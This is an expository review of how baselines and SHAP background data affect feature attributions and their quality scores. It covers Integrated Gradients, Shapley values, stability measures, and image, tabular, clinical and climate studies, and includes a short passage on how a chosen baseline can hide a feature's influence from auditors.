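# Can Feature Attributions Be Made Robust to a Poor Baseline by Design?

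## What a baseline is and where robustness can be built in

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to the output. A feature can be a pixel in a photograph, a word in a review or an entry in a loan applicant's record, and people usually read the scores as a heatmap or a ranked list. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied the technique to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores concentrated on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions, which a specialist would want to know before trusting the grade. These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that someone computes them for a finished model that was not designed to produce them.

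Most attribution methods compare a model's output when a feature is present with its output when the feature is absent. But a trained network needs a value in every input slot, and *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out that current architectures offer no way to remove a feature without retraining. Practitioners therefore use a baseline, or reference, which is an input (or set of inputs) that represents "feature absent", such as a black image, a row of zeros or an average record.

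The baseline that stands in for missing features must itself be a valid input, so a black baseline makes a missing pixel identical to one that is actually black. The pixels of a black cat already match this baseline and cannot receive credit, however much the model relied on them. A baseline is suboptimal for a given question if it hides features the model used or credits features it did not use. Researchers have tried to design methods that avoid this problem, so that users don't have to search for a good baseline. Judging these methods requires knowing where the baseline enters the calculation.

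### Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value

Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, takes a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, and scores feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The first factor is the distance from feature i's baseline value to its actual value. Inside the integral, x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). The partial derivative is the slope of the output with respect to feature i at that point, and the integral averages this slope over the line. The score is therefore the distance times the average slope. Software approximates the integral with a sum over sample points, and 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral.

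The baseline appears twice in the formula, and a poor one can distort the attribution in either place. It can make the distance zero, as with the black cat, or it can put the line in a region where the output is flat, so that the average slope is zero.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the profit they add on joining, averaged over all the orders in which the staff could arrive. With n features in place of employees and the model's output in place of profit, the score is

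φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are known, and the first is the share of orderings in which exactly those features come before i. Everything then hangs on v(S), the output "when only S is known". The model cannot supply that number until somebody fills in the remaining features, and three ways of doing so dominate practice:

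- A fixed baseline fills the absent features from one reference input: v(S) = F(x_S, x′_rest).
- A marginal average fills them from records drawn from a dataset, whatever the known features are: v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_rest)].
- A conditional average draws only on records that agree with the known features: v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S].

The marginal average is the same as computing scores with each record in turn as the fixed baseline and averaging them, as Expected Gradients does for IG. This avoids choosing a single baseline, but it mixes values from different people or images, and some of the mixtures never occur in reality. For example, a record might combine one person's weight with another person's body mass index. Such a record is out-of-distribution (unlike the training data), so the model's behaviour on it may not be informative.

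Conditional averages avoid impossible mixtures, but they are hard to estimate because, as Chen and colleagues remark, very few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall. They also spread credit between correlated features. The linear model that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted to diabetes data in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* ignored seven of its ten features. Conditional Shapley values still gave those features non-zero scores, while the fixed-baseline version gave them zero. Scoring unused features is plainly a fault in debugging, but it can help an auditor who suspects that a model uses a protected characteristic indirectly, through features correlated with it. Chen and colleagues defend both averages because they suit different purposes. The two averages give the same answer only when the features are statistically independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026)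 note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

### Four properties and what they leave open

Researchers often judge attribution methods by axioms, properties that hold for every model and input. Four come up constantly:

- Completeness: the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.
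- Specificity: a feature that the model does not use scores zero.
- Implementation invariance: two models that compute the same function get the same scores, whatever their internal wiring.

Additivity is usually stated as part of a slightly stronger axiom called linearity, and specificity is also called "dummy" or "Sensitivity(b)". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show in a few lines each that IG has all four properties. They also repair an earlier claim that IG is the only method of its kind to satisfy a certain set of axioms, to which other researchers had found counterexamples.

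In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's set-up, an attribution method is a function of the input, the baseline and the model. The axioms constrain how a method uses the baseline it is given, but they don't help choose one, because they hold equally well whether the baseline is terrible or sensible.

Completeness also needs a reference. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that it leads to a contradiction without one. For example, if a model always outputs 5 and the scores must sum to the output itself, they must total 5. But specificity gives every feature a score of zero, because the model uses none of them.

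### A baseline that reverses the ranking

A toy credit score is F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + 0.5·x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is time in the current job. Income above 1 adds nothing to the score, so an applicant with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

With a baseline of (0, 0), income rises by 2 along the line. Its slope is 1 over the first half, until income reaches the cap, and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so income's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Job tenure rises by 1 at a constant slope of 0.5, so its score is 0.5. With a baseline of (1.5, 0), income is above the cap along the whole line, so its slope and score are both 0. Tenure's score is still 0.5.

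| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of income | Score of tenure | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (1.5, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both rows the scores sum to 1.5 minus the output at the baseline, so both explanations are complete, but the ranking of the features flips from one row to the other.

A different attribution method would not have prevented this. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that when a function f depends on only one feature, any method with completeness and specificity must give that feature f(x) − f(x′). The toy score is a sum of two such functions, so any method that also has additivity must produce the numbers in the table. This includes fixed-baseline Shapley values. Methods can disagree when features interact. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives x₁ all the credit, while the Shapley value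 gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who provide this example, call the preference between the two results somewhat subjective. Solving the problem of poor baselines would not resolve this kind of disagreement.

Whether a baseline is suboptimal depends on the question being asked. If a lender wants to know why this applicant got 1.5 points rather than none, (1.5, 0) is a bad baseline because it gives no credit to income, which supplied two thirds of the score. But suppose most applicants have an income of 1.5, and the lender wants to know why this one scored higher than a typical applicant who has just changed jobs. Then the extra income made no difference, and (0, 0) is misleading because it credits income with an advantage that income did not provide.

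Averaging has the same problem. If half the records in a dataset are at (0, 0) and half are at (1.5, 0), the marginal average gives both features 0.5, and one extra record of either kind breaks the tie.

The problem also occurs in real language models. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) studies a version of the language model BERT that classed the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Random and conditional fill-ins both tended to misrank "plot" and "but", partly because a replacement word has its own influence on the output. In "plot is fun but brief", replacing "plot" with "practice" raised the model's probability of a negative review from about 0.03 to 0.51, so the word meant to represent absence affected the output more than the word it replaced. The size of the ranking error is somewhat uncertain, because the ranking Lu counts as correct is itself the best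 performer among candidates that language researchers proposed.

### Hidden baselines

Methods with no baseline setting may not be immune to a poor baseline, because some can be read as using one implicitly. Input×gradient, for instance, multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output at the input. Ancona and colleagues observe that it can be read as using a baseline of zero, since the factor xᵢ is IG's distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ with x′ᵢ set to zero. They observe the same of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer.

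This method does poorly on the toy credit score. The output's slope with respect to income is zero at x₁ = 2, so the scores are 0 and 0.5. They sum to 0.5, although the output rises by 1.5 between zero and the applicant's record. The method accounts for each feature's distance from zero but not for how the output changes over that distance.

The choice of baseline affects attributions even for a linear model. An intuitive way to score a feature is to multiply its coefficient by its value. Chen and colleagues point out that this implicitly compares the feature with zero, which can be an arbitrary label. In their example, a model makes its prediction from height, weight and gender. If the data encode male as 0, being male scores 0 for a male subject. If the data encode male as 1, and the model is adjusted so that its predictions stay the same, being male scores −10.

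A zero baseline is partly defensible. If a network has no biases and its activation functions pass through the origin, an all-zero input produces an all-zero output. Ancona and colleagues add that the output is often near zero even with biases, and they call the choice reasonable, although arbitrary. It is arbitrary in their own experiments on handwritten digits, for example, where they scaled the pixels so that the background was −1 and the pen stroke 1. A zero baseline then makes a "missing" pixel mid-grey, which is neither background nor stroke.

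The slope alone, without the multiplication, avoids a distant baseline, but it measures the effect of a small change in an input rather than the input's contribution relative to a baseline. Ancona and colleagues imagine a person with $100,000 in one investment, which will return 1.05 times the stake, and $1,000 in another, which will return ten times the stake. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, which correctly rank the second investment first for someone with a spare dollar to invest. Measured from zero, the first investment contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000, so someone who wants to know where the money came from needs the comparison with zero. Sarpong and Commey hold that every additive method has an explicit or implicit reference, and they want studies to report it. An implicit reference is harder to question because the user doesn't see that a choice was made.

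### Building it into the method or into the model

Practitioners usually respond to these problems by choosing the baseline carefully, case by case, after training. Sundararajan and colleagues advise looking for one that has an output near zero and carries no signal of its own. The second condition matters because a slightly altered photograph of a microscope can also score near zero for "elephant", and its details would then distort the explanation. For object recognition, a black image may be adequate. The advice often doesn't help with tables. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation (2026)* notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zero, mean and median can change the attributions fundamentally.

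Robustness by design means that the user no longer chooses the baseline, and it can be built in at two places. One is the explanation method, which sets or weights the baseline itself and leaves the model unchanged. Lu's remedy, for example, reweights the replacement words to favour those that, on their own, give the model no information about the label. Such methods are practical because they work on existing models. *InstaSHAP (2025)* gives the same reason for the historical popularity of fixed baselines and marginal averages, which need no significant changes to the model. The weakness is that the model still has to respond to artificial inputs that it was not trained to handle.

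The other place to build in robustness is the model. Its architecture or training can define what a missing feature means, so that the model handles partial inputs as a normal case. Chen and colleagues describe one version, in which developers train the model on inputs with missing features so that its output on a partial input directly estimates the conditional average. This method doesn't work on a finished model because it changes the training.

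It also still depends on a baseline, which the training data sets instead of the user. Suppose developers trained the toy credit score this way on records with incomes of 0 and 1.5 in equal numbers, and suppose income were unrelated to tenure. The model would do best to treat an unknown income as contributing 0.5, halfway between the contributions of the two groups, and the applicant's income would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Structure alone is also a weak safeguard. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that a network's built-in component for feature contributions can still capture spurious correlations unless its designers add further constraints.

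### What "robust" can mean

Claims of robustness are hard to compare because the word can mean different things. It can mean that the scores in the attribution map barely change when the baseline changes, that the features keep the same ranking even if their scores change, or that a measure of the explanation's quality stays stable across baselines.

Even in the toy example, the size of a change in the map does not determine whether the ranking changes. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0) lowers income's score from 1 to 0.6, but income still ranks above tenure, which scores 0.5. Moving it from (0.49, 0) to (0.51, 0) lowers income's score only from 0.51 to 0.49, but this reverses the ranking. Deletion and insertion scores, the most common quality measures, track the model's output as features are removed or restored in order of importance. They use only the order, so they are the same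 for the maps (1, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.5).

Baseline invariance is a strict form of the stable ranking. It requires the feature ranking to stay the same when one baseline is swapped for any other with the same model output. The two baselines in the table above have different outputs, so their flipped ranking does not violate it. A theorem limits how far any method can guarantee baseline invariance. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions (2023)* uses "robust" differently, to mean robust to small changes in the input or the model, with the way of removing features held fixed. A method can be very robust in this sense and still give different attributions for every baseline.

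## How much explanations change when the baseline changes

Researchers have tested how much attributions change with the baseline on photographs, patient records, climate maps and brain recordings. Changing the baseline produced a different explanation in some tests and made almost no difference in others. The results differ partly because the tests used different measures of stability, which respond to different kinds of change.

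### Measures of stability

The usual procedure is to explain the same prediction with two baselines and compare the two rankings of features. Spearman's rank correlation compares the rankings from top to bottom:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of features, and dᵢ is the difference between feature i's positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's tau has the same range, but it is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

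Readers of an explanation usually look only at the first few features, so many studies also report the overlap between the two top-k lists. The Jaccard index is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two top-five lists that share four features contain six different features in total, so their Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67.

Rank correlation and top-feature overlap can give opposite impressions of how much an explanation has changed. Suppose a model has 79 features, and a new baseline makes the top five trade places with the next five. Spearman's correlation is still 0.997, because the other 69 features haven't moved, but the top-five overlap is zero.

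A third approach checks whether a score for the maps' quality, rather than the maps themselves, stays the same across baselines. A stable score is weak evidence of stable maps because very different maps can earn the same score. One test in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) finds a map's centre of mass, covers a box around that point and records how much the network's output drops. A map that highlights only the middle of a picture gets the same score as one that highlights the left and right edges equally, because both have the same centre of mass. On 1,000 photographs, all the baselines tried performed about equally well on this test, and only slightly better than random noise. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee suggest that this is because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph. When they deleted the top-ranked pixels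 instead, the baselines did differ.

Measures computed directly on the attribution scores can also disagree. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) studied a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic flow whose known equations let them compute reference explanations. When they compared one family of methods with the reference for another family, the signs of the scores agreed 65 to 76 percent of the time, but the correlation between their sizes was only 0.19 to 0.33. They compared methods rather than baselines, but a baseline study that reports only one measure could miss the same kind of disagreement.

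### Images

Sturmfels and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale because those pixels matched the baseline, as with the black cat in the previous section. With a white or green baseline, the map instead leaves out pixels of that colour.

The problem also arises in medicine. In their example, a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar would get an attribution score of 0 for a patient whose level was 0, even though that level would be fatal.

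They tried several baselines that avoid a constant colour, and each had a drawback of its own:

- The maximum-distance baseline gives every pixel the valid value farthest from its own. On a scale of 0 to 255 that is always at least 127.5 away, so no pixel has zero distance. But the result still carries a lot of information about the original picture, which makes it a poor stand-in for missing information.
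- A blurred copy looks to a person like a picture with information removed. Smooth areas hardly change when blurred, however, so their pixels get little credit compared with edges and fine texture.
- Uniform noise draws each pixel at random from the valid range. Some pixels land close to their true value by chance and lose credit, which leaves random artefacts in the map.
- Gaussian noise centred on the picture's own values has the same weakness, and somebody also has to choose how wide the noise should be.

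Averaging the maps from many random baselines reduces the artefacts but takes more computation. The baselines can also be drawn at random from the training images, as in Expected Gradients. The user then chooses a distribution instead of a single image, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this only postpones the problem of choosing a baseline.

In the test that deleted top-ranked pixels, baselines drawn from training images and from uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the scores depend partly on how well the baseline matches the method of deletion. The authors call their settings for the blur and the noise somewhat arbitrary. Their article is good evidence that the baseline matters for images, but it doesn't show how much the maps change, because they did not calculate how strongly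 the maps correlated with one another.

Looking at the maps doesn't reveal which baseline is right either. One demonstration used images of handwritten digits, altered so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the correct label. A network trained on these images was over 99 percent accurate and relied heavily on the corner. Expected Gradients correctly showed this reliance. A simple edge detector, which ignores the network, traced the digits, and its output looked more like the explanation a person would expect.

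Explanations that use concepts instead of pixels also depend on the baseline. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) represents a concept such as "stripes" as a direction v in a network's internal activations a. One of its baselines removes an amount λ of the concept, so the concept's score is h(a) − h(a − λv), where h is the rest of the network. The score depends on λ, and the authors expect the best baseline to vary between applications.

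### Tables

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to tabular data in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*. They classified baselines as static (the same for every input) or dynamic (dependent on the input), and as deterministic (the same on every run) or stochastic (able to vary between runs).

| Baseline | Depends on the input? | Varies between runs? | Result in the deletion test |
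|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, such as all zeros | No | No | Good |
| Expectation (average over sampled training records) | No | Yes | Good |
| Gaussian noise around the input | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Blurred | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Uniform noise | Yes | Yes | Poor |
| Maximum distance | Yes | No | Poor |
| Neutral (a point on the model's decision boundary) | No | No | Not tested |

The experiments used five datasets with 11 to 561 features, covering body movement, card fraud, crime rates, spam and reoffending. Four attribution methods, including IG and two versions of SHAP, explained the predictions of small neural networks and support vector machines. The test replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and tracked the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A steep fall means that the model relied on those features.

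All four methods were very sensitive to the baseline, and no baseline was best everywhere. The uniform and maximum-distance baselines often did little or no better than a random one. Uniform noise had done well on photographs, so the ranking of baselines did not carry over from images to tabular data. Haug and colleagues think uniform draws represent mixed tabular data poorly and produce unrealistic records, and that the maximum-distance baseline may be an outlier. They tentatively conclude that baselines work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data.

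This would also explain why a constant baseline did so well. The authors had standardised the continuous features, giving each a mean of zero, so a row of zeros, their example of a constant, is the average record for those features. In unscaled data, the same row could be a very unusual record.

These results concern the quality of the rankings, not the similarity of the maps. The constant and blurred baselines performed almost identically, but they could still have credited different features.

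### Background data in SHAP

Most practitioners encounter this problem through SHAP, a family of methods and software for estimating Shapley values. SHAP fills in absent features with values from a set of records called the background, which is usually a random sample of the training data.

Like other baselines, the background affects the explanations even of linear models, and *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives an example. Each feature's score was exactly its contribution to the output when the background was all zeros, but the scores were drastically different when the background was 100 records drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. They changed because a linear model's Shapley value is φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − b̄ᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight and b̄ᵢ is its average in the background. The uniform records average about 5, so a feature with a value of 5 scores about zero, and the score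 of a feature with a value of 3 changes sign.

Backgrounds can differ in size and composition, and most studies have varied the size. *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, which relates features of brain scans to age and cognition, calls size the most influential setting in approximating Shapley values. Three medical studies have measured the effect of size by drawing the background repeatedly and comparing the explanations.

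Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care from 44,918 admissions. They drew 100 backgrounds of each size and ranked the variables by their total absolute score over 13,476 held-out cases. To compare two rankings, they split each into quarters and calculated the Jaccard index within each quarter. They also used BLEU, a measure from machine translation, to check how many neighbouring pairs of variables stayed together in the same order.

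Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, explained predictions of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Their model has 207 rules over 79 attributes. They ran SHAP five times for each of 3,670 patients, each time with a new background of 30 patients.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) studies a system that warns of deterioration in cardiac intensive care. The system uses 86 features and makes a new prediction every five minutes. Boulanger drew ten backgrounds at each of five sizes and compared the features that SHAP ranked in the top five.

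| Study | Background records | Measure | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrico and colleagues | 30 | Jaccard, top ten | 0.433 |
| Umbrico and colleagues | 30 | Spearman | 0.592 |
| Boulanger | 25 | Overlap, top five | 0.776 |
| Boulanger | 100 | Overlap, top five | 0.869 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 100 | Jaccard, by quarter | 0.868 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1,000 | Jaccard, by quarter | 0.924 |
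| Yuan and colleagues | 100 | BLEU, by quarter | 0.432 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1,000 | BLEU, by quarter | 0.644 |

In Yuan and colleagues' results with 100 records, the number that SHAP's documentation suggests, the rankings look stable by the Jaccard index but unstable by BLEU. This is because the variables mostly stayed in the same quarter of the ranking, but their order within it kept changing. For example, if two neighbouring variables swap places within each of two quarters of a twelve-variable ranking, the Jaccard index is still 1. BLEU is 0 in those two quarters and 1 in the others, an average of 0.5.

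The order was least stable in the middle of the ranking. With 100 records, BLEU was 0.478 in the top quarter, 0.269 in the second, 0.360 in the third and 0.619 in the bottom. Users can therefore trust which variables SHAP ranks at the very top or bottom more than the order of those between. Using more records improved stability throughout; for example, the variance of the scores for age fell from 153 with 100 records to 11 with 1,000. People use small backgrounds because computing time grows in proportion to the number of records.

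The two newer studies confirm that scores vary with the background sample, but by different amounts. In Boulanger's system, agreement between draws rose until the background had about 100 records, gained only 0.013 more at 200 and fell slightly at 500. An overlap of 0.869 means two draws shared an average of 4.65 of their top five features. In the study by Umbrico and colleagues, a Jaccard index of 0.433 means two top-ten lists shared about six features.

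The background may not have caused all of the variation that Umbrico and colleagues found. Their version of SHAP also estimates each score from a random sample of 300 feature combinations, a tiny fraction of those possible with 79 attributes. For comparison, they repeated LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to random variations of the input. Its rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.619 between runs, only slightly higher than SHAP's 0.592, so random sampling alone can produce rank agreement that low. But LIME's top-ten lists were much more consistent, with a Jaccard index of 0.671. Boulanger used a version of SHAP for decision trees that doesn't sample combinations, which probably explains some of the difference between the studies.

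This instability can affect people who never see a SHAP score. Boulanger's system passes the top five features to a language model, which writes the physician a short alert naming the two main drivers. Boulanger points out that the top two features could change even if the top five are stable, and that the stability of the top two has not yet been measured.

A larger background gives a more precise estimate of the scores relative to one particular population, but none of these studies shows that it removes the dependence on a baseline. The background's composition determines that population. In Boulanger's data, 4.4 percent of the five-minute windows preceded a deterioration, so a random background of 100 contains four or five of them. The explanations therefore compare each patient with a typical patient, who is mostly stable. Boulanger considers this defensible for use at the bedside but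 stresses that it is a choice. A background with equal numbers of stable and deteriorating patients would make a different comparison, and enlarging the random sample would never bring the scores closer to the ones that comparison would produce.

### When the baseline matters a lot, and when it doesn't

Higgs and colleagues describe a climate experiment in which the choice of baseline mattered more than the choice of method. Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the global mean temperature from a map of temperatures for one year, then explained its prediction for 2022 with three baselines. With a map of zeros as the baseline, the tropics and subtropics received most of the credit. With the average for 1850–1880, the explanation highlighted land and the mid-latitude oceans, the regions that made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period. With a map for 2025, which was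 only 0.3°C warmer than 2022, all the scores were small. IG and a version of SHAP gave almost identical results when they used the same baseline.

At the other extreme, Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, found that changing the baseline had little effect. They trained a network to detect depression from EEG, recordings of electrical activity at 19 points on the scalp. The network classified about 91 percent of the 70 patients and 70 healthy people correctly. They then ran IG with an all-zero baseline and with random Gaussian noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. Kendall's tau between the channel rankings from the two baselines was consistently high, they report, and the top channels varied little. Their account is slightly unclear, because they describe the alternative to the zero baseline as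 Gaussian noise in one place and as specific to each subject in another.

The design of the test made a stable result likely. The authors had normalised each channel to a mean of zero, so the zero baseline was an average signal rather than the absence of one, and the Gaussian noise was also centred on zero. They also took the absolute value of each score and averaged over 400 time points, then over subjects and five trained networks. These steps can hide differences between individual explanations. The result supports the modest conclusion that the overall ranking of 19 channels did not depend much on which of two similar baselines they used.

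Another result from the same study suggests that a less similar baseline might have mattered. The study also included a version of SHAP with 40 real training segments as the background. Its channel ranking had a Kendall's tau of only 0.36 to 0.44 with those of the other methods, while IG and Grad-CAM, a method based on the network's last internal layer, had a tau of 0.93 with each other. The SHAP run differed from the IG run in both method and baseline, so the study doesn't show which of them caused the gap.

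All the baselines that Haug and colleagues tested did equally well on their fraud data, which is another null result. Most of the features in that data came from a principal component analysis, which packs as much of the variation as possible into the first few features. Haug and colleagues think that deleting those first few features removed most of the useful information, whichever baseline they used to rank the features. They also advise caution because the classes were extremely unequal in size.

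Additive models like the toy credit score in the previous section help to explain why results differ so much. If gᵢ is the part of the output that depends on feature i, that feature scores gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ) with baseline b. Switching to baseline b′ changes that score by

gᵢ(bᵢ) − gᵢ(b′ᵢ)

The change in scores depends on how differently the model treats the two baselines, and not on the input. Two features switch rank only if the change in one score relative to the other is larger than the gap between them. In the toy example, income's score fell by 1, more than its lead of 0.5 over job tenure.

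A ranking is therefore stable if the model responds similarly to both baselines, as probably happened with the EEG signals, or if a few features have much larger attributions than the rest, as may have happened with the fraud data. The three climate baselines were far apart, and no region kept its lead when the baseline changed. Text is often unstable for the same reason, since a single replacement word can change the output a lot, as it did in Lu's film reviews.

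The formula may also explain why explaining more cases doesn't solve the problem. A new background shifts a feature's score by the same amount for every case, so the shifts don't average out. This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that their rankings still fluctuated after they added up the scores of more than 13,000 patients.

### Using the baseline to mislead

Anyone who controls the baseline can also change an explanation on purpose. Kindermans and colleagues showed one way to do this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017). They added a constant c to every input and adjusted the original network F to cancel it out, which gave a new network G with G(x + c) = F(x). The two networks give the same answer for every input, so a user would expect the same explanation.

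With a zero baseline, IG can give different explanations for F and G. For G, IG follows the line from 0 to x + c, which is the line from −c to x in the original units, so the explanation is the one F would get with −c as its baseline. By choosing c, a developer can obtain the explanation for any baseline while appearing to use the neutral value of zero. If the baseline moves with the data, from 0 to c, G gets the same explanation as F.

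This can also happen by accident. Suppose the lender in the toy example records income as the difference from a typical income of 1.5, and adjusts the model so that every credit score stays the same. The applicant's income is now recorded as 0.5 instead of 2. A zero baseline now stands for an income of 1.5, which reverses the ranking as before. Normalising data involves the same kind of shift. For example, Higgs and colleagues note that normalising data from the Lorenz system changes what zero represents, from a state the system never visits to its average state.

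With SHAP, the person who selects the background can hide a feature's influence without changing the model or inventing data. If the lender uses only records with incomes above 1, where extra income no longer raises the credit score, income gets an attribution of 0 for every applicant who earns more than 1. The attributions still add up correctly. The same trick could hide the influence of a protected characteristic from an auditor if most of the background records share the applicant's value for it.

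An auditor can guard against this by drawing the background independently and checking whether the explanation changes. The check works poorly with small samples, because explanations also differ between random draws. In the breast cancer study, two runs with random backgrounds of 30 patients shared only about six of their top ten features, so a feature missing from one list would be weak evidence of manipulation. Explanations vary less with large random backgrounds, which makes a deliberately selected background easier to detect.

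## Why scores for explanation quality depend on a baseline too

Researchers can't tell which baseline is right by looking at attribution maps, so they usually compare explanations with a quality score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the deletion and insertion scores in *RISE* as an alternative to human judgement, because these scores test an explanation against the model rather than against what a person expects to see.

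### How the scores work

The deletion score takes four steps:

1. Rank the features from most to least important according to their attributions.
2. Replace the top feature with a value that stands for its absence, and record the model's output.
3. Replace the second feature as well, then the third, until nothing of the original input is left.
4. Average the recorded outputs, which gives the area under the output curve.

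A low deletion score is good because it means the output fell as soon as the top features were removed. Insertion starts with an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the original features in order of importance, so a high score is good.

The replacement is a second baseline, separate from the attribution method's, and somebody has to choose it. The toy credit score from the first section, F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + 0.5·x₂, shows the effect for the same applicant, who has an income of 2 and a job tenure of 1. Each curve below lists the output at the start and after each step, and its score is the average of its last two values.

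| Replacement | Ranking | Deletion curve | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion curve | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Income first | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 1, 1.5 | 1.25 |
| (0, 0) | Tenure first | 1.5, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0) | Income first | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.25 | 1, 1, 1.5 | 1.25 |
| (1.5, 0) | Tenure first | 1.5, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 |

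Both scores are better for the ranking that puts income first when the replacement is (0, 0), and for the ranking that puts tenure first when it is (1.5, 0). Attribution methods produce the same ranking for each point when they use it as their baseline. The scores therefore can't show which baseline is better, because the tester has to choose between the same two baselines before running the test.

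The two scores are also closely related. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the most important features first is the same as deleting the least important first, if both use the same replacement. In the table, the insertion curve for "income first" is the deletion curve for "tenure first" in reverse.

In practice the replacements usually differ. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred copy of the picture for insertion. They chose the blur because sharp-edged regions on a plain canvas can create false evidence; an oval region, for example, might look like a balloon. Blurring also gave every method a higher insertion score. It was unsuitable for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but they show that the replacement affected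 the scores from the beginning.

### Rankings of attribution methods

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, examined how much the replacement matters for real image classifiers. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a widely used network, with over 2,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. They then changed the replacement and ranked the methods again. Their insertion test covered 14,000 explanations and 11 replacements:

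- five solid colours: zero, a random colour, the average and median colours of the dataset, and the average colour of the photograph;
- uniform and Gaussian noise;
- the picture's own pixels, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
- two versions that scramble the picture's frequency components.

The deletion ranking depended so strongly on the replacement that a researcher could choose one that favours a particular method. The insertion ranking was much more stable. Picard and colleagues repeated the tests on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, with 6,000 explanations and nine replacements. Deletion was just as unreliable there, and insertion was less stable than on the ResNet50. They present these results as charts of the rankings, so it is hard to compare how much the rankings changed with the rank correlations in the previous section.

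Picard and colleagues argue that the stability of insertion scores is misleading. They measured how unusual each partly replaced image was by its distance, in the network's internal representation, from the nearest training image. They also marked the steps that supplied 80 percent of each score. For insertion, most of these steps used out-of-distribution images, while for deletion they used images much closer to the training data. The researchers chose the 80 percent cut-off, and it doesn't measure how much of the score is unreliable.

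The difference comes from the shapes of the curves. With a good ranking, the deletion curve drops early, so most of its area comes from the first few steps, when the image is almost intact. The insertion curve rises early, so much of its area comes from steps where most of the image is still missing. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion gives a high score to any method that quickly makes the image look normal to the network again. The same methods may do this for every replacement, which would keep the ranking stable without showing that the explanations are correct. This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is that stable rankings and unusual images occur together, and no experiment separated the two.

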